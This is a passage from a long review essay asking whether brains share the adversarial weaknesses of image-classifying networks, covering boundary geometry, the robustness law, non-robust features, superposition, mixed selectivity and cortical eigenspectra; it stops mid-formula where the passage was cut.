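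Real networks are not like this. Ford and colleagues measured how much noise made networks err 1% of the time on a given picture, then used a gradient attack to look for the error nearest the clean picture. Most of the errors they found were about as far away as they would be if the boundary were flat. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, but the attack found one at 0.189.

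Adversarial training weakened the link between errors in noise and errors near clean pictures. In a robust network for small photographs, errors were further from clean pictures than a flat boundary would predict. A robust network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations without getting better at classifying noisy pictures. The link therefore holds in many networks but is not a theorem, and we would have to measure the shape of the boundary in human vision before applying the link to people.

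For some distributions of inputs, geometry can force errors to lie close to clean inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

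"Adversarial Spheres" proves that for any classifier with error rate μ, the average distance to an error is at most of order −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√500, which is about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. Only a classifier that makes no errors can escape this limit, and a simpler network whose design suited the task did so when it had unlimited training data.

The proof depends on inputs covering a sphere evenly. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a classifier could in principle keep its errors at the far end of a direction with large variation. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a region that contains 1% of handwritten digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from digits in general. The errors of an ordinary network with a similar error rate were only 1.3 away.

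Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, similarly estimated that the geometry of CIFAR-10 photographs would allow a classifier to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on more than 93% of them, though they didn't build such a classifier. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data occupy a small enough part of the input space. They studied the question partly because people seem to be robust, which is hard to reconcile with proofs that nobody could be. The textbook-style account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

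### The cost of learning smoothly

A limit on capacity enters the argument directly in Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They asked how many parameters a learner needs if its output must not change abruptly. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. If L is small, no small perturbation can change the output much. For a learner with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, they proved that, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the closeness of the fit,

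L ≳ √(nd/p)

If the learner has about as many parameters as examples, L must be at least of order √d. To keep L constant, the learner needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs to fit the examples.

The proof uses the fact that in high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match a random list of labels. The probability that any one such function matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A learner therefore needs about e^(nd/L²) functions to choose from. Since p parameters provide only about e^p, p must be at least about nd/L².

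The law has several conditions:

- The labels contain noise, so the input does not fully determine the label.
- The learner fits its examples more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern, which means that it has partly memorised the noise.
- The inputs are spread out enough for smooth functions to be nearly constant on them.
- The parameters have limited size, and the output changes smoothly as they change.

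ImageNet has about 14 million pictures with roughly 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the pictures vary in only about a hundredth as many dimensions, which implies that a robust network needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called this discussion highly speculative, and the result depends heavily on their guess. They also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, which would lower the minimum to 0.6 billion parameters, a size some of those networks had already reached.

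Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the same bound for inputs with more extreme values, if the learner doesn't have too many parameters for its number of examples. A companion paper by Peter covers some sequences in which each input depends on the previous one. Seeing a continuous stream rather than a shuffled set of photographs therefore doesn't by itself exempt a brain from the law.

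Brains most plausibly fail the law's condition that the learner memorises noise. A child who once hears someone call a dog a cat doesn't have to store that mistake. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply to a learner that stops fitting its data once its error falls to the noise level. People do memorise some nearly arbitrary pairings, such as faces and names, but the law requires relatively few parameters for this. Five thousand faces that vary in 2,000 dimensions would require about 10 million parameters, and V1 alone has more than 100 million neurons.

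Even a brain that met every condition might be hard to attack. L is the function's steepest slope anywhere, but Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an extremely small average slope. Such a function could be almost flat around nearly every picture a person will ever see. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee robustness, since Peter cites models that remain easy to attack at any size.

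Limited computation might matter more than limited storage. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed tasks for which a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient learning algorithm of a broad type can find one. A brain could therefore have enough synapses for robust vision and still be unable to learn it. It is unknown whether recognising objects is a task of this kind.

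### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial weaknesses to the data. In the paper's terms, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives the worst perturbation within the size limit, and non-robust if it does not. A standard network learns to use any feature that improves its accuracy, including non-robust features that people do not use, so an attacker can change its answer by changing those features.

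To show that such features carry real information, they perturbed every CIFAR-10 training picture so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then changed the label to match. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

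In a harder version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so the features people use consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary pictures.

On this account, a learner's vulnerabilities depend on what it was trained to do. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon because people decide which changes to a picture ought to matter. Brains learn from moving scenes under changing light, and they guide action as well as name objects, so they may not rely on the patterns that help a network label still photographs. But they could rely on other fragile patterns.

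The account doesn't explain everything, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that vulnerability could have other causes. They also edited pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on these pictures gave some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), but their network classified only 2.0% of pictures correctly under attack at a limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network with adversarial training. They think the edited pictures still contain non-robust features.

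Crawford and colleagues also studied perturbations that fool one network but not others of the same design, which they call adversarial bugs. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of perturbations designed to fool only one network, but for fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial perturbations. When perturbations had to be small, a sizeable share of the successful ones were bugs, while larger perturbations mostly changed features of the data. If brains have such bugs, they might differ from person to person, and eye movements might be enough to undo them.

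### Vulnerable before any training

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that networks that have never seen any data usually have adversarial weaknesses, so fragile patterns in the data can't be the only cause. The proof covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture, with random weights and two possible answers. For a given input with d values, a single gradient step reverses the answer with a probability of at least 95%. If few of the values are close to zero, the step's length is about 1/√d of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√d is 1/388.

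The output for a given input is usually of moderate size, its slope is not too small, and the slope hardly changes over the step. Following the slope therefore carries the output past zero, where the answer changes.

"Most" in the paper's title refers to networks with random weights, not the trained networks people use. Training can move the output further from zero or make the slope gentler, and the proof doesn't cover either change. Because an untrained network hasn't learned to recognize anything, the result shows extreme sensitivity rather than mistakes about what a picture contains. The proof also requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that don't grow through the network, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. The result suggests that such networks normally start out sensitive, but a brain is neither convolutional in this strict sense nor untrained.

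### Existing, near, findable and shared

The claim that brains have adversarial weaknesses may mean that errors exist, that they occur near ordinary inputs, that an attacker can find them, or that brains share them with machines.

**Errors exist.** Anyone who reliably misidentifies some picture has an error in the relevant sense, and visual illusions and camouflage suggest that everyone does.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite the noise argument and suggest that people may inevitably have adversarial examples because they sometimes make mistakes. This follows for noisy pictures if the mistakes depend on the picture. For clean pictures, the argument also needs an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary or the distribution of natural images, and no general theorem establishes such an assumption for human vision.

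Even if a perceiver makes errors on inputs close to ordinary ones, an attacker may be unable to find them. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks where errors are near but no efficient attacker can find them, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. In their basic design, each input carries a short digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input must forge a new signature, which is possible with unlimited computing time but not in practice. Natural scenes carry no signatures, and it is an open question whether anything similar could protect image recognition. An attacker can't compute a brain's gradient, which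 gives the brain a different kind of protection.

None of the general arguments implies that brains and artificial networks make the same errors. Veerabadran and colleagues say that people and networks need not be susceptible to the same adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues would expect shared errors where two learners rely on the same fragile patterns, and Stevinson and colleagues would expect them where two systems pack their features in the same way. Whether either condition holds depends on the particular brain and network.

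Showing a person a picture that was perturbed to fool a network tests all four claims at once. If the person reliably makes the predicted mistake, all four are true for that picture at that perturbation size. If the person does not, only the claim of a shared error is false for that perturbation, and the other three remain undecided.

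## Do brains pack features together, and does it cause errors?

Brains use sparse codes, and many of their neurons respond to combinations of variables. Both facts are compatible with superposition, but neither proves it, and there is little direct evidence that any brain area represents more features than it has dimensions. There is stronger evidence that overlapping codes cause mistakes. These mistakes occur when inputs are similar or numerous, and researchers found them without using an optimiser to search for inputs that cause errors.

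### Redundancy and sparse coding

Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so neurons that each signalled the brightness of one point would mostly duplicate one another. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems recode their input to remove such redundancy. Suppose that two neighbouring points are each bright half the time and match 90% of the time. If each point has its own neuron, which fires when that point is bright, an average of one neuron is active. After recoding, one neuron could fire when the first point is bright and the other only when the two points differ. These two neurons would carry the same information with an average of 0.6 active.

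However, codes without redundancy are often very vulnerable to noise, as Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) point out in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. An error in the first neuron makes both points wrong in the recoded pair, but only one in the original pair.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned the search for an economical code into an optimisation problem. They treated a small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns φ_i, each in some amount a_i. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use a common version of the quantity to minimise:

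E = Σ_x [ I(x) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x) ]² + λ Σ_i |a_i|

Here I(x) is the brightness at point x. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the patch from the patterns, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty favours using few patterns. If one pattern in amount 1 rebuilds a patch exactly, and so do two others in amounts of about 0.71 each, the penalty is 1 for the single pattern and about 1.41 for the pair. A penalty on squared amounts would be 1 in both cases.

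Learning alternates between finding the best amounts for each patch and adjusting the patterns to fit those amounts. With natural photographs, the patterns become short edges, each with its own position and orientation. *Design principles of the sparse coding network* describes them as strikingly similar to the receptive fields of neurons in the primate visual system, where a receptive field is the part and pattern of the input that drives a neuron. The resemblance suggests that V1 uses a sparse code, although other objectives might yield similar patterns.

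*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) calls this result superposition under a different name. That description fits the image, because the patterns can outnumber the points in the patch and must then overlap, but it may not fit V1. In the model each pattern has its own neuron, and by Beyeler and colleagues' figures, V1 has more than 100 neurons for every fibre in the optic nerve. V1 may therefore be unpacking features that overlap in its input.

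Highly selective neurons elsewhere in the brain also fit a sparse code. The "grandmother cell" recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Suppose each neuron there responds to 100 of the 20,000 people and things a patient knows, and an experimenter shows the patient 100 unrelated pictures. About 39% of the neurons will respond to at least one picture, and 77% of those will respond to exactly one, even though each neuron responds to 100 things the patient knows. Such recordings show that few neurons respond to each item, but they don't show whether features outnumber neurons.

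### How a small population can carry many features

A group of neurons can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are present at once. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that M neurons can carry N features, of which at most K are present at once, if M is larger than about a constant times K log(N/K). With 10,000 features and ten present at once, K log(N/K) is about 69, so a few hundred neurons might be enough, depending on the constant.

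Two inputs are indistinguishable only if the difference between them produces no activity. If each input contains at most K features, the difference involves at most 2K. So if no set of 2K feature directions can cancel out, every such input produces its own pattern of activity. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, no two directions cancel, so the activity identifies any single feature and its amount. But pairs of features can be ambiguous. For example, features 2 and 5, each in amount 1, together produce the same activity as feature 1 in amount of about 0.62.

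Recovering the features takes more computation than a linear readout. The decoder has to find the sparsest set of features that accounts for the activity, which Klindt and colleagues note is NP-hard in general. They also cite a proof that a standard sparse autoencoder can't achieve the best possible recovery because it estimates the features in a single step. A packed population may therefore contain all the information about its features while interference still distorts a simple readout.

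The guarantee also offers little protection against an attacker, because it covers only inputs with few features. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the attacker's tiny changes to 9,999 features add up to about ten times the total in the natural input, so the attacked input is no longer close to sparse.

### Why some neurons respond to combinations

Neurons with mixed selectivity are common even in early vision. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews recordings from V1 and V2 in which a neuron's selectivity for colour was unrelated to its selectivity for orientation. If separate groups of neurons handled the two, neurons selective for one should have been less selective for the other.

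Mixed neurons are useful when the right response depends on a combination of features. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues showed two macaques a colour followed by a shape. Blue with a square and green with a diamond each predicted a reward, and the other two combinations did not. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so neither the colour nor the shape predicts the reward alone.

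Suppose that one neuron fires at rate 1 for blue and 0 for green, another fires at rate 1 for a square and 0 for a diamond, and only the blue square and green diamond are rewarded. A linear readout multiplies the two rates by weights w₁ and w₂, and the sum must exceed a threshold θ only on rewarded trials. The green diamond requires 0 > θ, and the blue square requires w₁ + w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The two unrewarded combinations require w₁ < θ and w₂ < θ, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ < 2θ. These results contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

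A third neuron that fires only for a blue square solves the problem. Take a score of −1 for each spike from the colour neuron, −1 for each from the shape neuron and +2 for each from the mixed neuron:

| Combination | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | Mixed neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond (reward) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond (no reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Green square (no reward) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
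| Blue square (reward) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of −0.5 separates the rewarded combinations from the others. The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron that only added colour and shape would not help, because any weighted sum that included it would still be a weighted sum of colour and shape.

Miller and Fusi (2013) made the same point about a task in which a monkey has to match a second picture to a first. A linear readout can't give the correct answer from neurons that represent the two pictures separately, but it can if one neuron is added that distinguishes the second pictures only after a particular first picture.

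The mixed neuron adds a dimension. With two pure neurons, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and a straight line can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. With the mixed neuron as a third, the four points no longer lie in one plane, and a flat boundary can divide them in any way. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) generalise this to high-dimensional activity, which lets a simple linear readout produce a huge number of different responses. If the activity for eight conditions spans as many dimensions as possible, the readout can produce all 2⁸ = 256 assignments of "yes" and "no" to them.

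### Dimensionality and mistakes

In 2013, Miller and Fusi published an analysis of recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behaviour. Neurons there mixed the task's variables in diverse nonlinear ways. The population still carried information about each variable after the researchers removed each neuron's individual selectivity for it. The activity's dimensionality was high on correct trials and collapsed when the monkeys made errors.

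Mice showed a related pattern in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, where the correct turn depended on a combination of two visual cues (their XOR). Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials than on correct ones. The difference in V1 was smaller. The mice took about as long on error trials as on correct ones, and the two kinds were interspersed, which makes inattention a less likely explanation for the missing information and the errors. But neither experiment changed the dimensionality of the neurons' activity to test whether this caused mistakes.

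High dimensionality is not always best for the prefrontal cortex. Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons there, starting with the macaques' first session with the colours and shapes. Early on, a linear readout could recover the colour, the shape and their XOR, as we would expect if neurons mixed the variables at random. As the monkeys learned, colour and shape became harder to decode, as did the shape's width, which had never mattered. XOR remained as easy to decode.

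To measure dimensionality, the researchers tested decoding accuracy for all 35 ways of dividing the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two groups of four. Average accuracy fell with learning, and the share of variance along the direction in which activity varied most rose from 47% to 58%. When the monkeys later saw new stimuli under the same rule, the old and new conditions lined up along a shared direction, so the same readout could work for both.

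The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so the evidence that they learned comes from how often they looked away before an unrewarded outcome. The researchers also sampled new neurons in each session, so they could not follow how individual neurons changed. But the pattern suggests that the cortex represents many combinations before the animal learns the rule, then drops the unneeded ones. Dropping them would reduce the pressure to pack features together, at least when an animal does one task for a long time.

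### Telling inputs apart and treating them alike

A code that separates every combination of features can also separate two noisy views of the same thing, which an animal has to respond to alike. This is easier if the two views produce overlapping patterns of activity. *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) studied model neurons that mix several sources of information through random connections. Neurons that responded to many inputs generalised well, but those that responded to few were better at distinguishing similar inputs. In the realistic cases examined, the best compromise was for each neuron to respond to about a tenth of inputs. Sparse coding and mixed selectivity are therefore compatible, and Panzeri and colleagues suggest that they may work best together.

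The insect smell system shows how a firing threshold can set the compromise. In a locust, signals from about 800 neurons reach some 50,000 Kenyon cells, which represent odours sparsely. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* combines measurements of this circuit with a mathematical model. If a Kenyon cell fires only when its input is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, roughly 1% of the cells respond to an odour, as experimenters observe. Relative to the size of each population, similar input patterns become more similar among the Kenyon cells, and dissimilar ones become more different. The threshold therefore suppresses typical small disturbances. But the calculation concerns typical patterns, and an attacker could look for the few changes that push many Kenyon cells over their thresholds together.

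Nonlinear mixing can also make a code more reliable. Johnston and colleagues considered stimuli described by K variables, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values of O variables. An order-one code has separate neurons for red and for square, while an order-two code has a neuron for red squares. The code needs C(K, O) × n^O neurons, where C(K, O) is the number of ways to choose O variables from K. Each stimulus activates C(K, O) of these neurons.

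The energy of a response is the sum of the neurons' squared activity. The squared distance between the two most similar stimuli, divided by this energy, is 2O/K, so more mixing places stimuli further apart for the same energy. The numbers below are for six variables with ten values each.

| Variables combined by each neuron | Neurons needed | Neurons active | Smallest distance at equal energy, relative to order one |
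|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.45 |

Noise causes an error when it moves the activity more than halfway to the response for another stimulus. If halfway is two standard deviations of the noise in the order-one code, the chance of mistaking the stimulus for one particular neighbour is 2.3%. At the same energy, the chance falls to 0.23% for order two and 0.027% for order three. This is why Johnston and colleagues find that mixed codes can make orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure ones, even with the same number of spikes.

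However, the mistakes that remain can be larger. In an order-one code, the stimuli nearest to the true one differ from it in a single variable. In the order-six code, all other stimuli are equally far away, so a mistake can get every variable wrong. The analysis also covers only random noise added after the neurons have encoded the stimulus. It doesn't limit how far a small change to a picture could move the neurons' activity during encoding, which is what an adversarial perturbation exploits.

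### Mixed selectivity is not superposition

Nonlinear mixed selectivity gives a population more dimensions. The order-two code in the table, for example, spreads a few variables over many neurons, using 1,500 neurons for 60 values. In superposition, a population represents more features than it has dimensions. A population can be full of mixed neurons and still have a separate direction for every feature it represents.

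In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite growing evidence of mixed selectivity in biological systems as a reason to assume that those systems use superposition. They correctly add that superposition typically produces mixed neurons, but mixed neurons also arise without it, as in the XOR example, where three neurons represent colour, shape and their combination in three dimensions.

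It's hard to tell whether brains pack features together, partly because the experimenter decides which features to count. A task that varies colour, shape and width, with two values each, has eight combinations, whose average responses can differ along at most seven dimensions. These three features can't outnumber the neurons if the experimenter records hundreds of them. The same neurons might also represent thousands of features that the task never varied, and the experimenter couldn't tell from the recordings.

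The definition of superposition also varies. Liu and colleagues require more features than neurons, while Klindt and colleagues require only that the features add linearly and that some of their directions aren't at right angles. They say this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Brains probably meet this weaker condition easily, since there is no obvious reason for evolution or learning to put every pair of features at exact right angles. A readout that measures activity along one feature's direction will then pick up some interference from others. With enough dimensions, a linear readout with different weights can cancel that interference, but if there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout can cancel it for every feature.

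### The evidence from monkeys and people

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) say there is ample evidence of superposition in neural networks. Their article, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combines existing theories into one framework and connects work on superposition to old questions about coding in brains. The most direct evidence from brains is in an earlier analysis, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023).

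They looked for directions in activity space that are easier to interpret than single neurons. They used a standard clustering method to group pictures by the population's response, and took the centre of each group as a direction. Then they measured how much the pictures that most strongly drive each direction resemble one another. Their automatic measure of resemblance agreed reasonably well with people's judgements for early layers of an image network, but less well for later layers.

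They applied the method to two datasets, the responses of 449 recording sites in monkey IT cortex to 1,379 pictures and the responses of 159 neurons in a face-selective area to 2,100 faces. In both, the directions were easier to interpret than single neurons. Some directions in the first dataset corresponded to faces, round objects or keyboard keys. In human brain scans, the directions were also easier to interpret than individual measurement points, and they matched better between people and between scanning sessions.

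The results are good evidence that useful information in visual cortex lies along directions that combine neurons, but they don't show that there are more of these directions than dimensions. Features at right angles can produce the same pattern, as the earlier rotation example shows. Averaging over many noisy neurons could also produce some of the advantage. In the brain scans, each measurement point combines the activity of many neurons, so a point that responds to several features is only weak evidence that its individual neurons do.

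In a control from the same work, Klindt and colleagues found that directions in artificial networks were easier to interpret than neurons even before training. A network with random weights has learned no features, so this advantage alone isn't evidence of learned superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found a similar problem with automatic scores for language models.

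There is also evidence for dedicated neurons. Liu and colleagues note that neurons' preferences are strikingly similar across individuals and species, from V1 to face-selective cells. If brains packed features together arbitrarily, we would expect single neurons to match less well between individuals. Important features such as faces may have their own neurons while rarer features share neurons, but nobody has shown that visual cortex works this way.

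Comparisons between brains and artificial networks are indirect evidence at best. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, replaced the units of image networks with sparse features extracted by autoencoders. This typically improved linear predictions of brain responses from the networks. The improvement suggests that superposition in the network had obscured features the two systems share, but it doesn't show how the brain arranges those features.

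### Why small recordings can't settle the question

Recording a small sample of neurons can create the appearance of superposition. Suppose that a brain area has 10,000 neurons and represents 1,000 features as directions at right angles to one another, each spread over many neurons. An experimenter who records 100 of those neurons sees 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, and these overlap by about 0.1 on average. A later brain area that receives signals from all 10,000 neurons would have no interference, because the directions do not overlap across the whole population.

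A small set of pictures causes the opposite error. The average responses to 1,379 pictures can't span more than 1,379 dimensions, and features that never appear in the pictures don't affect the recordings. An area that represents 100,000 features could therefore appear to have more neurons than features. To establish superposition, researchers would need to record a large share of an area, show enough pictures to reveal most of its features, and identify those features reliably.

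Identifying features is unreliable even in artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit without noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can find different sets of features. They leave open whether brain activity fits a model of sparse features that add linearly, and whether autoencoders trained on brain recordings would be good enough to test that model.

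Superposition in the language models used to study brains can also mislead researchers. They often use a model's internal features to predict brain activity, then interpret the fitted weights as a description of what each part of the brain responds to. *Disentangling Superpositions* points out that when the model's features overlap, different combinations of them can predict identical brain activity, so the weights don't reveal which features the brain uses.

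Superposition also complicates comparisons between two populations. Liu and colleagues proved that standard similarity scores depend on how features are packed as well as which features are present. If two systems represent the same 1,000 features through unrelated random connections to 100 neurons each, their similarity score is only about 0.09 out of 1. Two systems that share fewer features can score higher if they pack their features less tightly. A low score between a monkey and a network, or between two monkeys, is therefore weak evidence that their features differ.

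### Errors from overlapping codes

Behavioural experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because an experimenter can test whether more overlap leads to more mistakes without first listing every feature. The clearest case comes from fruit flies. A fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, which activate a neuron called APL. APL then inhibits the Kenyon cells, so only a small share responds to each odour.

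When researchers disrupted this feedback loop in 2014, more Kenyon cells responded to each odour and the patterns for different odours became more alike. The flies could no longer learn to distinguish similar odours, but they could still do so with dissimilar ones, which shows that they could still smell and remember.

Sparseness helps because it reduces the overlap between the patterns for different odours. If each odour activates a random 5% of the 2,000 cells, two odours activate 100 cells each and share about five. If each activates 20%, they activate 400 each and share about 80, so the overlap rises from 5% to 20% of each pattern. Similar odours share more than this because they drive many of the same inputs. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* reports that the most reliably responding cells overlap for similar odours, so they don't help to separate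 them. Less reliable cells carry information that distinguishes the odours, but an animal needs many trials to benefit from it.

A local code would cause other errors. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains that if a single Kenyon cell encoded each odour, a fly would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to fire.

Training can change how a fly uses an overlapping code. In *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, flies learned to avoid two odours, A and B, but not their mixture, a task with the form of XOR. After one round of training, they treated the mixture like its parts. After five rounds, they chose the mixture while still avoiding A and B alone. The work suggests that the APL neuron helps by shifting the balance from generalising to discriminating.

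The fly experiments are good evidence that overlap between the patterns for different inputs causes errors. They aren't evidence of superposition, because the Kenyon cells far outnumber the neurons that send them input. The flies confused odours that really are similar, and the experiments did not test whether a tiny change could make one odour smell like a very different one.

Overlap may also limit how much people can hold in mind. In *A flexible model of working memory*, Bouchacourt and Buschman (2019) simulated a layer of sensory neurons linked to a second layer by random two-way connections. The second layer keeps the activity going after the stimulus has gone. Because the connections aren't tuned to any particular content, the network can remember arbitrary inputs. But different memories use overlapping sets of neurons in the second layer, so each additional memory disturbs the others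 until some are lost.

In this model, the sharing that makes the memory flexible also causes interference, which limits its capacity. The model reproduces several known features of working memory, which makes this explanation plausible. But the limit could also have another cause, such as a fixed number of storage slots or a limited resource that all the memories share. A stronger test would measure how much memories overlap in the brain and use that to predict which ones a person will confuse.

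Errors can also occur when a population represents the right features without representing which ones belong together. Suppose a population represents a scene by adding up the directions for its features. A blue triangle and a red square produce blue + triangle + red + square, the same sum as a blue square and a red triangle. Klindt and colleagues list this binding problem as an open challenge for theories in which features add linearly. It occurs even if all four directions are at right angles, so adding dimensions to separate individual features would not solve it.

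Neurons that respond to combinations of features would solve this problem, as they solve XOR. For example, a neuron that responds only to blue triangles distinguishes the two scenes. But the number of neurons needed grows quickly, and the six-variable code above needs a million to cover every full combination. Johnston analysed the alternative, in which separate populations represent different features of several objects and a later stage matches them up. The rate of wrong matches depends on how much the populations' shared features overlap and how distorted they are, and limited resources constrain both.

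When an experimenter briefly shows several coloured shapes while keeping the viewer's attention busy, the viewer sometimes reports the colour of one shape with the form of another. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions. Feature integration theory explains them by proposing that the brain first processes colour and orientation separately and needs attention to combine them, though Rentzeperis and colleagues partly dispute the theory.

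Experiments on timing suggest that the separation is incomplete. In one described by Rentzeperis and colleagues, people watched a colour and a tilt change together and had to say which colour went with which tilt. They could do this only below 3 changes per second when the colour and tilt were in different places, but at rates more than six times as fast when both belonged to the same pattern. Neurons that respond to both colour and orientation could explain the difference.

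Wrong pairings can also occur without interference between features. In another experiment that Rentzeperis and colleagues review, viewers perceived changes in colour about 63 milliseconds before simultaneous changes in tilt, and so matched a new colour with an old tilt. This delay would produce mistakes even if colour and tilt had entirely separate neurons. Illusory conjunctions are therefore weaker evidence of interference than the fly experiment, in which researchers changed the overlap and saw a specific loss of discrimination.

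## Does the way cortical activity spreads over dimensions protect perception?

Researchers struggle to count the features in a brain area, but they can measure how its activity spreads over dimensions without identifying those features. One theory is that visual cortex spreads its activity over as many dimensions as it can without letting tiny changes to a picture cause large changes in activity. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns average sensitivity in an unlimited population of neurons, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Experiments with artificial networks only partly support the theory.

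### Efficient codes and smooth codes

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal many pictures and plots each response as a point in activity space. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on. The eigenspectrum lists the variances along these directions, from largest to smallest.

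If two neurons respond independently, each with a variance of 1, the eigenspectrum is 1, 1. If they always respond identically, their joint responses lie on a diagonal line and the eigenspectrum is 2, 0. The second neuron adds no information, though it helps to average out noise. A code without redundancy, like the one Barlow proposed, therefore has a flat eigenspectrum. Spreading activity over many dimensions also makes a linear readout more flexible, as in the XOR task.

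However, a flat eigenspectrum makes it hard for a code to be smooth, that is, to produce similar activity for similar pictures. The largest components mostly follow coarse properties of a picture, and the smaller ones follow fine details. If thousands of fine-detail components vary as much as the coarse ones, a slight change to the picture can alter most of the activity. A steep eigenspectrum avoids this but leaves much of the population's capacity unused.

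Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured the eigenspectrum of about 10,000 neurons in V1 of awake mice. They showed the mice 2,800 natural images twice each and counted only the variance that recurred on the second showing, to exclude random fluctuations. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n, so the hundredth component had about a hundredth of the variance of the first. The pattern persisted after the researchers removed the correlations between neighbouring points in the images, so it was not simply a result of those correlations.

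A 1/n eigenspectrum lies between the two extremes. With 10,000 components, the first ten contain 30% of the variance and the first hundred contain 53%, but the last 9,000 contain nearly a quarter.

### Where the limit on smoothness comes from

Stringer and colleagues proved that a smooth code can't have an eigenspectrum that falls much more slowly than this. A model from Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, shows why. The stimulus is a single angle θ, such as the orientation of a line, and the neurons come in pairs that respond to it with waves:

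n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

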